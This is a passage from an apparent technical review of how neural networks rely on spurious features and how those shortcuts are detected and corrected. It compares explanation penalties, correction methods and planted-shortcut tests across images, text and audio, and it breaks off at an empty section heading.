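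*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from language models that such features may not keep their meaning on new data. In the successful example, increasing the activity of features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, improved a model's performance on programming tasks that required them, a narrow skill with a clear test. In an unsuccessful one, researchers had used chat-formatted data to find a feature for refusing harmful requests, but it did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its training data, and changing a feature can have different effects on similar inputs.

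Lee and colleagues explain part of the problem with a hypothetical translation model. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man mentioned is a doctor. A neuron that is active for these sentences could represent "doctor" or "male", and only sentences in which the two don't occur together can show which. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is biased because it uses the masculine form based on profession, but if it represents "male", the model may just be translating the gender given in the sentence.

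Drains and pneumothorax coincided just as completely in the classifier's training images. A feature that the language model describes as a drain could therefore also respond to the edge of a collapsed lung, which the description alone would not reveal. The 600 balanced images helped distinguish the two because they included drains without a pneumothorax and pneumothorax without a drain. However, all the images came from CheXpert, so the experiment did not test whether the flagged features still respond to drains in radiographs from another hospital, where the tubes, scanners and printed text may differ.

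## Does penalising a spurious feature make a model generalise better?

Once an edit test has confirmed that the knee network relies on the hospital tag, the engineer can try to fix the problem by cropping the tag out of every image or leaving the tagged images out of the training set. She could also keep the data and change the training so that relying on the tag increases the error that training tries to reduce. Researchers have tested many versions of this last approach, and most raise accuracy on images where the spurious feature misleads the network. However, they often fix the problem only partly, and nearly all of them work only if someone has already identified the feature.

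### Adding the explanation to the training objective

Training normally minimises the prediction loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Rieger and colleagues add a second quantity in their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP):

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation error

explanation error = Σ | β(x_S) − target |

Here S is a group of features the user chooses, such as the pixels of a tag, and β is the group's contextual decomposition (CD) score. The target is the score the group should have, which is 0 for a spurious feature. The sum runs over all images and chosen groups, and λ sets the weight of the explanation error.

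Suppose a network correctly classifies a mole as benign with a prediction loss of 0.1, but a coloured patch next to the mole has a CD score of 2. With λ at 0.5, the total loss is 0.1 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.1. Almost all of it comes from the patch, so training will mainly reduce the patch's score, although the prediction was already right. (Rieger and colleagues first rescale the CD scores into probabilities, which this example leaves out.)

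An older method, "right for the right reasons" (RRR), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises the input gradient instead:

explanation error = Σ (∂ output / ∂x_j)²

where j runs over the pixels that the user has marked as irrelevant. This penalty inherits the gradient's weakness with saturated features, because a gradient of zero means a penalty of zero, however much the network relies on the tag. CDEP has a different blind spot. In the earlier example of a single unit with weights of −3 and 4, CD gave the tag a score of 0 although the tag lowered the unit's output by 3. A penalty on that score would leave the reliance untouched.

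The two penalties also differ in the time and memory they need. Minimising a gradient requires calculating the gradient of a gradient, which takes extra time and more than doubles the memory needed. CD scores come from the forward calculation, so CDEP needs only ordinary gradients and a small, constant amount of extra memory. CDEP also lets the user freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few.

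### Coloured digits

Rieger and colleagues tested the penalties on ColorMNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour. They inverted the colours in the test images, so a network that has learned to identify digits by colour will be wrong nearly every time. They also used DecoyMNIST, where a grey patch in a random corner indicates the digit during training. The table shows accuracy on the test images, averaged over thirty runs. Expected gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images.

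| Training | ColorMNIST | DecoyMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| RRR | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Expected gradients | 10.0% | 97.8% |
| CDEP | 31.0% | 97.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

All three penalties work on the grey patch, which has its own pixels that the user can mark. Colour is harder because it occupies the same pixels as the digit. Rieger and colleagues solved this by penalising the CD scores of single pixels. One pixel can carry a colour but not a shape, so a network penalised for using single pixels has to combine them.

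An accuracy of 0.2% is far below chance because the network relies so heavily on colour that inverting the colours leads it to the wrong digit. RRR did not change this. Expected gradients reached 10% only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same answer to every image, so the network used neither colour nor shape. Only CDEP made the network use some shape, but at 31.0% accuracy it still misread more than two thirds of the digits, which the DecoyMNIST results show are easy to read. The researchers note that converting the images to grey would solve the task, but this would not work where colour also carries useful information, as it does in photographs of moles.

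### Skin cancer

The more realistic test used the ISIC skin images, in which only benign lesions have coloured patches beside them. The researchers located the patches with a program that divides each image into segments and selects those whose colour differs from skin. They set the target for these segments to zero and retrained the last layers of a VGG16 network.

Results for this experiment appear in both the 2020 paper that introduced CDEP and the 2021 chapter by Singh and colleagues, but the figures differ. Each figure is an AUC averaged over three runs.

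| Training | 2020, no patches | 2020, all images | 2021, no patches | 2021, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Untreated, patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.93 | not reported | not reported |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In both versions, CDEP does slightly better than the untreated network and RRR does much worse. The RRR result is weak evidence against gradient penalties in general, because RRR used so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train it on batches of 16 images with a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

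The untreated network's AUC falls from 0.96 on all the images to 0.93 without the patched ones, but this drop doesn't by itself show that the network relies on the patches. Every patched image is benign, so removing them also changes which benign lesions are in the test. In an invented test set, half of the benign images have a patch. A model that ignores patches ranks malignant lesions above unpatched benign ones in 85% of pairs, and above patched ones in 95%, because the moles in the patched images happen to look more harmless. Removing the patched images therefore lowers its AUC from 0.90 to 0.85.

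One network in the 2020 paper was trained without patched images, so it could not have learned that patches go with benign lesions. Its AUC still fell from 0.93 to 0.88 when the patched images were removed from the test, almost as much as the untreated network's. If half of the benign test images have patches, all the paper's networks except RRR ranked malignant lesions above patched benign ones in about 98% or 99% of pairs. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from something other than the patches in those images, such as the moles or the photography.

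The scores on unpatched images are more informative, since these images have no patch to help or mislead the network. CDEP gained 0.02 in AUC over the untreated network in both versions, and the 2020 results varied little between runs (a standard deviation below 0.006). This suggests that the penalty pushed the network to learn a little more about the lesions. However, leaving the patched images out of training, a much simpler remedy, achieved about half of that gain. CDEP scored 0.01 higher than this remedy in AUC, and its F1 score was 0.61 against 0.59.

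The collection has no images of the dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch next to it, so neither test set contains any. An AUC on these data therefore cannot show whether the retrained network would still miss a cancer because of a patch.

### Why a clean heatmap is not enough

GradCAM heatmaps highlighted the patches less after the network was trained with CDEP. This is better evidence that the network relies less on the patches than low CD scores would be, because training directly lowered those scores and GradCAM uses a different method. It does not prove that the network ignores the patches. The network may have learned to detect a patch from its shadow or edge, outside the segment that the researchers marked. It may also treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, which the penalty cannot prevent because an image without a patch has no patch pixels to penalise.

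Marking the spurious feature can also fail. Rieger and colleagues noticed that patches received less attribution when their colour was far from a white person's skin tone, perhaps because the network could identify those patches more easily. The program that located the patches compared the colour of image segments to that same skin tone, so it might mark the wrong regions in photographs of darker skin.

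A direct test of the repair would be to paste a patch into a malignant image and run the network again, as Nauta and colleagues did with their own network. The untreated and retrained networks should both be given the same pairs of images, along with a control edit such as ordinary skin pasted in the same place. Suppose the patch lowers the average probability of cancer from 0.80 to 0.50 in the untreated network and from 0.80 to 0.55 in the retrained one, while the control edit lowers it by 0.02 in both. The retrained network then still has most of its reliance on the patch, even if its heatmaps look clean. If the patch lowered the retrained network's probability by only 0.02, the same as the control edit, there would be no sign of reliance left in those images. The chapter reports AUC, F1 scores and an inspection of heatmaps for its retrained network, but not this test.

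### Five correction methods compared

Delzer and Bender published a broader comparison in April 2026. They trained biased networks and applied five correction methods to each, under conditions meant to resemble medical practice, where data are scarce and the shortcut is strong.

| Method | What it changes | Needs labels for the spurious feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss | Yes, for all training and validation images |
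| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on equally large groups | Yes, for enough images to form the groups |
| P-ClArC | Removes the feature's direction from the activations | Yes, for a representative sample |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | Yes, for a representative sample |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | Adds counterfactual images that a teacher has labelled | No, but it needs a teacher |

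Sagawa and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) on Waterbirds. Its groups are the same combinations of label and spurious feature as in worst-group accuracy.

The two ClArC methods start from the feature's concept activation vector v, the direction that TCAV also uses. P-ClArC inserts a step that resets the activations a along this direction to their average value among images without the feature:

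corrected a = a − (v · a − v · z) v

where v has length 1 and z is that average. With v = (1, 0), z = (0.5, 1) and a = (3, 2), the corrected activations are (0.5, 2). Every image ends up with the same value in the first position, so later layers can no longer use it. If the real evidence partly lies along the same direction, they lose that as well.

RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the training loss, as RRR does, but for a direction in the activations instead of a set of pixels:

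total loss = prediction loss + λ × (∇ₐh(a) · v)²

The term in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. If this sensitivity is 2, the penalty is 4λ. Working with activations helps with features, such as colour, that occupy the same pixels as real evidence.

CFKD corrects the training data. For each image, a generator makes counterfactuals that flip the network's decision, and a teacher judges whether the true class has also changed. In the earlier example, where the watermark is bolder but the mouth is unchanged, the teacher would say no, and CFKD would add the counterfactual to the training set as "not smiling". The network would then have another example of the rare combination, a watermark without a smile. CFKD discards counterfactuals in which the person does smile.

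### What the comparison found

The comparison used five sets of images. In Squares, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is spurious. In one set of CelebA portraits, the task is to tell whether a person is smiling, and the boldness of a watermark is spurious. In another, the task is to tell whether the person is blond, and gender is spurious. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, some with breast cancer metastases, and the spurious feature is the colour cast, which depends on the hospital. Follicles contains images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and the size of the follicle is spurious.

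For every set except Follicles, Delzer and Bender drew 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the feature and 98% of the other lacked it. In the asymmetric version, half of one class and only 2% of the other had the feature. Each rare group therefore had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images, and the researchers kept its natural imbalance.

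The uncorrected networks were highly accurate on validation data. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network's accuracy was 99.0% on validation data but 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size. The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, for methods with access to the true group labels.

| Data | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
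| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
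| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Nearly every correction improved accuracy. Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy rose from 64.7% to between 68.8% (DFR) and 84.1% (CFKD). CFKD came first in six rows and second in two. But on asymmetric Camelyon17 it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while the simpler DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 60.5%. A different method came first in each of the three medical rows, and CFKD's lead over DFR on Follicles is too small to mean much with a test set of about 150 images.

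Bender helped develop CFKD and the generator it uses. That does not make the results wrong, but the study's design also favoured CFKD, which matters more. In practice, a human expert would be the teacher, but here it was an "oracle", a network that the researchers had trained on a version of the data with equal groups. Through the oracle's judgements, CFKD used balanced data that the other methods never saw. An engineer with such data could train a network on it directly. A human teacher would not need balanced data, but would have to judge 4,000 counterfactuals, four for each of 1,000 images, and would sometimes be wrong.

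The other methods also received outside help, in the form of true group labels, which CFKD did not use. But DFR and Group DRO worked under unfavourable conditions. DFR's inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that all the methods would have the same data, which gave DFR only 32 images on most datasets. The network had usually memorised all 32 and classified them correctly, so DFR had almost no error to learn from. DFR did much better on Follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network still misclassified some. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained.

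Delzer and Bender also suggest that DFR failed on Squares because it can change only the last layer, while brightness may be easier to separate in earlier ones. Their own CFKD result counts against this, because accuracy on the symmetric version rose to 94.5% even though they retrained only the last layer there too. Evidently, the earlier layers still encoded the small square's brightness, and DFR lacked enough suitable images.

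### Group labels from SpRAy

Four of the five methods need to know which images contain the spurious feature. Hospitals rarely have such labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine sets, failing on both versions of the blond task, the asymmetric smiling task and symmetric Camelyon17.

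SpRAy's labels were almost perfect on Squares. On symmetric smiling, it put 30 faces into a rare group that had only ten members, and just 20% of the 30 belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. After trying many settings, the researchers had to draw the boundaries by hand on a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps. They knew what they were looking for, and doubt that someone who did not could have drawn the same boundaries.

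In some of its failures, SpRAy grouped images by features that nobody had planted. In Camelyon17, it grouped them by a black bar that covered part of the picture and happened to appear in only one class. In the blond task, it grouped them by background colour. The networks may have learned these features as further shortcuts, although no edit confirmed this. The groups would help an engineer search for unknown features, but they cannot provide labels for the feature she wants to remove.

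Poor labels sometimes made a correction harmful. On Follicles, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with true labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. P-ClArC improved on the uncorrected network in all five sets, so it seems to tolerate wrong labels better.

### Choosing among corrected models

A correction method produces a candidate model for each combination of settings, and someone has to choose one. Delzer and Bender chose the candidate with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a rare group has two validation images, misclassifying one of them lowers that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5.

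Luck can therefore determine which model is chosen. In a symmetric set, a model that is right only half the time on the rare groups has a one in sixteen chance of classifying all four rare validation images correctly. The P-ClArC search covered 13 positions in the network, two classes and two ways of computing v, or 52 combinations in total. If all 52 were right only half the time on the rare groups and their errors were independent, about three would still classify all four images correctly.

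Tuning on the validation images sometimes led to bad choices. On the asymmetric blond task, P-ClArC worked best on the test images when inserted after layer 6, but the validation images favoured layer 1. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6%, but computing v the other way, with all other settings unchanged, would have given 81.1%. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings, and settings that worked on one dataset could fail on another. The results in the table therefore reflect both each method and an unreliable way of tuning it. They also come from only one biased network per dataset, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if the networks were retrained.

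CFKD avoided the two-image problem by using a different measure, the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This measure needs no group labels, but it relies on the oracle, which CFKD also used in training. CFKD therefore had better information than the other methods both for training and for choosing a model.

### Separating the feature inside the network

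Müller and Berens studied methods that divide a network's internal representation in two, a strategy called feature disentanglement. Their networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for the task (z₁) and two for the spurious feature (z₂). Training minimised

classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two halves depend on each other. They compared three choices of D with an adversarial method, in which a second classifier tries to read the spurious feature from the representation while training makes this as hard as possible. They also tested rebalancing, which shows the network images from the rare groups more often.

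In the training data, the spurious feature matched the label in 95% of images. The researchers then measured AUC on a balanced test set and on an inverted one, where the feature pointed to the wrong label in 95% of images. The table shows the results for fluid around the lungs in CheXpert radiographs, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from z₁, where 50% is guessing. (The adversarial method has only one representation, so its figure refers to that.)

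| Training | AUC, balanced | AUC, inverted | Sex readable from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

The standard network did worse than guessing on the inverted set, which is strong evidence that it relied on sex or something correlated with it. Rebalancing recovered most of the lost performance, and adding distance correlation gained only another 0.01. Adding distance correlation helped more on retinal scans, where the spurious feature was an artificial filter applied to the whole image. AUC on the inverted set was 0.74 with standard training, 0.90 with rebalancing and 0.98 with both methods.

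Müller and Berens treat a representation as better when a classifier reads the spurious feature from it less accurately. But a feature that can be read from the activations need not affect the prediction. On handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the spurious feature, an engineer who judged repairs this way would have rejected two networks that did better than the standard one on the inverted set. The standard network had an AUC of 0.88 on that set, and thickness was readable from its activations with 80% accuracy. With rebalancing, the AUC was 0.97 and thickness was readable with 84% accuracy. With rebalancing and a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, the AUC was also 0.97 and thickness was readable with 98% accuracy.

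The formula for maximum mean discrepancy may explain why it separated the halves so badly. Müller and Berens use it to compare the distribution of values in z₁ with that in z₂. Two identical halves would therefore score about zero, even though each could be predicted exactly from the other. Distance correlation and mutual information do not have this flaw, because they are zero only if the halves are independent.

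Corrections also tend to help more when the shortcut is stronger. On the digits, no method improved much on standard training when the feature matched the label in up to 85% of cases. At 95%, most gained 5 to 10 points of AUC on the inverted set, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. Correcting a network for a weak correlation may therefore help little, and it can introduce new errors. RoentMod's retrained network, for example, learned to treat one disease as evidence against another.

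### Where the studies disagree

Boland and colleagues (2025), who also work with medical images, correct networks by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher learns from a small set of images without the shortcut. The student learns from the large biased set while also learning to match the teacher's intermediate layers. Boland and colleagues report that this worked better than standard training and group-based methods, and often performed nearly as well as a network trained on clean data.

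The studies differ on how well simple balancing works. In the experiments by Müller and Berens, rebalancing worked almost as well as any other method on chest radiographs. Boland and colleagues found that distillation beat such group methods, and in the comparison by Delzer and Bender, DFR's balanced subset helped least on average. The number of rare images probably explains part of the difference. Müller and Berens selected their training images from 100,014 radiographs, so even a rare group could contain many different patients, whereas repeating eight images more often gives a network nothing new to learn from.

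The studies also differ on where in the network a correction should act. Boland and colleagues target intermediate layers because diffuse noise and localised marks appeared at different depths in their networks. This agrees with P-ClArC's results on Squares, where it worked best right after the first layer when the spurious feature was the brightness of the whole background. But Müller and Berens applied their penalty only to the final representation and still corrected for a filter that covered the entire image, and CFKD succeeded on Squares by retraining the last layer. Neither result rules out an advantage for intermediate layers, because Müller and Berens's penalty also changed the earlier layers during training and CFKD had the oracle's help.

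A direct comparison would give every method the same small set of clean images. Boland and colleagues' teacher uses such a set, CFKD's oracle was trained on balanced data, and DFR was designed to use held-out images of this kind. If DFR then matched the others, the clean images would explain most of the improvement, and a hospital could choose the cheapest method.

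## Do the results of a check carry over to other tasks and kinds of data?

Most of the tests described so far used photographs or medical images. An engineer may want to know whether their results apply to a network that reads clinical notes, or to knee radiographs when the published test used hands. The test procedure is to plant a feature, confirm that the model relies on it, and see whether an explanation points to it. Researchers have reused this procedure for text and sound with few changes. However, the ranking of explanation methods often changes, so the best method for hands may not be the best for notes. The evidence also counts against assuming that a model cleared on one task is safe on another.

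### Planting features in text and sound

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, adapted the procedure to text classifiers. They used single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Into these texts they planted made-up words, which formed one of three shortcuts:

- Single word: one made-up word signals the first label and another signals the second.
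- Word in context: the same words signal a label only if a further made-up word is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both words are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate a known problem in which classifiers trained on IMDB learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the words after it.

To plant a shortcut, the researchers copied real texts, inserted the words at random positions and labeled the copies by the rule, whatever the text said. These copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put single made-up words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one word alone did not predict the label.

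The researchers then trained one network on the enlarged data and another on the original data, and tested both on texts whose labels followed the shortcut. The first kind of network was right at least 99.7% of the time, and the second was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The first must have used the shortcut, because nothing else in those texts indicated the label. They scored explanations only for networks that used the shortcut, so their results don't measure false alarms.

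In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise four emotions in recordings of speech, after adding a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording and in no others. Its AUC for "happy" was 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a network trained and tested on the original recordings. This is good evidence that the network used the coughs.

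Their explanation method works like LIME, but with stretches of time instead of image patches. It cuts a recording into 100-millisecond segments, silences random segments in many copies and records the network's score for each copy. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) then learns to predict the score from which segments were silenced. The segments that help most with this prediction count as the most important.

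These explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, measured by comparing segments inside the cough with those outside it. In a four-second recording with a 0.4-second cough, a typical cough segment would outrank about 33 of the 36 segments outside the cough.

Bolaños and colleagues also show an explanation of one recording for the network trained on the original speech. That network relied most on the word "great", but the explanation also gave the cough some importance. They suggest that a cough disturbed the network's score because its training data contained very few coughs. Without an average AUC for this second network, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.92 comes from learned reliance on the cough and how much from the cough being unusual.

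They conclude that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it, but they did not test this with listeners. A cough is an easy case because it is short and anyone can recognise it. Bolaños and colleagues cite reports of spurious features in speech recordings used to detect Alzheimer's disease, where recording conditions varied. Background hum or a room's echo lasts for the whole recording, so no segment would stand out. Blur causes the same problem in images, because no region would stand out.

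### Finding cues in text without planting them

Text has one advantage over images: a computer program can often check exactly whether a cue is present. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use this to search for cues that nobody has named in advance. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
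2. The researchers remove duplicates and faulty programs, then keep patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. They look at texts that contain the pattern but do not have the label it usually goes with. If the classifier predicts that label there more often than in texts without the pattern, the pattern stays on the list.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
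5. They compare the classifier's output before and after the edit:

Δp = P(label | edited text) − P(label | original text)

If the classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.70 before the edit and 0.60 after it, Δp is −0.10, a drop of 10 percentage points. A pattern counts as exploited if the average drop is statistically significant and more than 3 percentage points. Steps 2 and 3 find correlations, and only the last two steps test whether the classifier relies on them.

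The main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The language model proposed 625 patterns, which the statistical steps reduced to ten. BERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text, exploited nine of them. RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pre-training, exploited six. Removing shared words from a pair had the largest effect, cutting up to 15 points from BERT's probability that the second sentence follows. The three patterns that only BERT exploited were all cues for contradiction.

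The pattern with the strongest association, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, failed the check for both networks. The odds of contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this example is weak support for it. The average drop was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that passed, so the pattern presumably failed the significance test. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which leaves few texts to edit.

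On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, both networks relied on all ten selected patterns. Seven of these concerned religion, race, sexual orientation or related social issues. Removing religious words, for instance, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points. But the largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". Insults are real evidence that a comment is toxic, so a person still has to decide which patterns are spurious.

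The drops are also upper limits on the effect of each pattern. When a comment contained several of the patterns, the edit removed them together, so the drop measured for one pattern included the effects of the others. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT. An edit can also change more than it should, although 94 of 100 accepted edits in a manual audit kept the correct label.

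The search cannot find cues such as style or topic because every pattern has to be a program, but it can run on data without a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first two steps to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers from AI systems. The patterns they found included answer length, formatting and apologetic refusals. Because there was no model to test, these patterns are only known to be correlations in the data.

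### Removing the image from models that also read text

Models that answer questions about medical images can also learn shortcuts from the questions. If "Is there a fracture?" usually has the answer "yes" in the training data, a model can score well without using the radiograph. An engineer can test for this by removing the image, or swapping it for another patient's, and measuring how accurate the model still is.

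Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the right image and 72% with a blank one, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 30 points above guessing, 22 do not require the image. A blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so a useful second test is to swap in an image from a patient for whom the correct answer is the opposite. If the model nearly always repeats its first answer, the image rarely affects the decision.

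A large loss of accuracy without the image would show that the model uses the image, but not which part. A model that detects pneumothorax from chest drains would lose accuracy, but so would a sound model. SpurLens, a 2025 method by Hosseini and colleagues for models that take images and text, is more specific because it compares accuracy on images with and without a suspected cue. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this measures correlation, since the cue occurs naturally and the images can differ in other ways, as can patients with and without drains.

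### Does the best explanation method stay the best?

Bastings and colleagues measured how many of the planted words each method put at the top of its ranking. Precision is the share of the k top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of words in the shortcut. These are the results for single sentences from film reviews:

| Method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single word | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
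|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The length of the gradient is the best measure for BERT and one of the worst for the LSTM, while multiplying the gradient by the input gives nearly the opposite result. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let signals bypass layers, but they did not test this. Even for the LSTM alone, the best method for a word in context is not the best for an ordered pair. Each network was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.50 and 0.99 is too large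 to dismiss.

The first two rows come from the same gradient. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which researchers must reduce to one score. For a gradient of (3, −4), the length is 5 and the mean is −0.5. Positive and negative values cancel in the mean, which can make an influential word look unimportant. An earlier study used the mean and found single planted words only 12% to 13% of the time, a poor result that Bastings and colleagues attribute to that choice. A recommendation to "use gradients" is therefore too vague to carry over even between two studies of the same network.

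LIME is the only method in the table that stays above 0.75 throughout, so it might be the safest choice for someone who cannot run a test. But on toxic comments, its precision for a word in context was only 0.59 with BERT.

The audio results are more encouraging. On all five benchmark tasks, the random forest was the best of three models for turning copies with silenced segments into an explanation. The tasks included detecting a spoken word, dog sounds and music. But the best way to hide a segment varied. Noise worked better for counting drum beats, and silence worked better for the three tasks that shared one network. Bolaños and colleagues suspect the best choice depends on the network.

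In the same study, the ranking also depended on how the researchers scored an explanation. SHAP came last when they compared explanations with the known position of each drum beat, but first when they measured how far the network's score fell after hiding the segments rated most important. So two published rankings can disagree even if they use the same data, network and methods.

### Randomisation tests on object detectors

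An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, so each detection has five outputs to explain: the class and the four box coordinates. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) used random weights and shuffled labels to test guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors.

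For the test with random weights, the researchers scored heatmaps by eye on 15 images. A combination of detector and explanation method lost points if the randomised detector's heatmap looked like an edge drawing or contained artificial patterns, and gained points if features such as texture changed. The highest possible score was 7. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods, and SSD, an older detector, scored 5 with all four. Faster R-CNN, also older, scored 5 with integrated gradients and 1 with guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, although the method clearly mattered too for Faster R-CNN.

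Guided backpropagation failed this test on image classifiers but got a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because it is identical to the plain gradient there. The two methods differ only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. Results for "guided backpropagation" can therefore describe different methods on different architectures.

The verdicts on the detectors are less certain than they appear from the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues report that all the methods pass the test with random weights. They conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, although the label test they describe used an SSD detector trained on images of marine debris. In that test, the heatmaps changed for every class, substantially for a chain but only in intensity and texture for some other objects. The researchers therefore recommend running the test separately for each class.

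### The argument against task-agnostic explanation

In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) argues that such reversals follow a pattern. Researchers introduce an explanation method and demonstrate it in a simple setting, then others devise a stricter test that the method fails. Later studies dispute that test or reach the opposite result on other tasks, until it is unclear which version of the method suits a given task. She traces this pattern in methods for images, text and graphs, and concludes that none of them reliably explains models across tasks.

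One example from text is attention, the weights with which many language networks combine information from different words. Researchers often displayed these weights as explanations. In 2019, Jain and Wallace reported that the weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting a word, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that changing the weights separately for each text was unfair, because no single trained model would produce all those weights. When they trained a whole model to use different weights, the weights differed less. A third group noted that all these studies had tested only one type of language task, and reported that attention explained more in others.

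The argument is a convincing warning against trusting a method because it worked elsewhere, but it does not show that explanations fail on every task. For example, the gradient's length found nearly all the planted words in BERT, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of data and shortcut. Some of the disagreements Chaszczewicz describes arose because researchers compared explanations with each other without knowing whether any of them was right. Planted features remove that problem because the answer is known, but she points out that results on such data may not generalise to real data.

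The ranking of correction methods also depends on the task. On BERT, the most effective method for sentence pairs was a version of product of experts, in which a simple model learns the suspected cues so that the main model learns them less. It raised accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shared words are a misleading cue. DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups, brought no improvement on HANS. On toxic comments, DFR did better, raising worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while the same version of product of experts reached only 64.7%.

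### Does a clean result carry over to another task?

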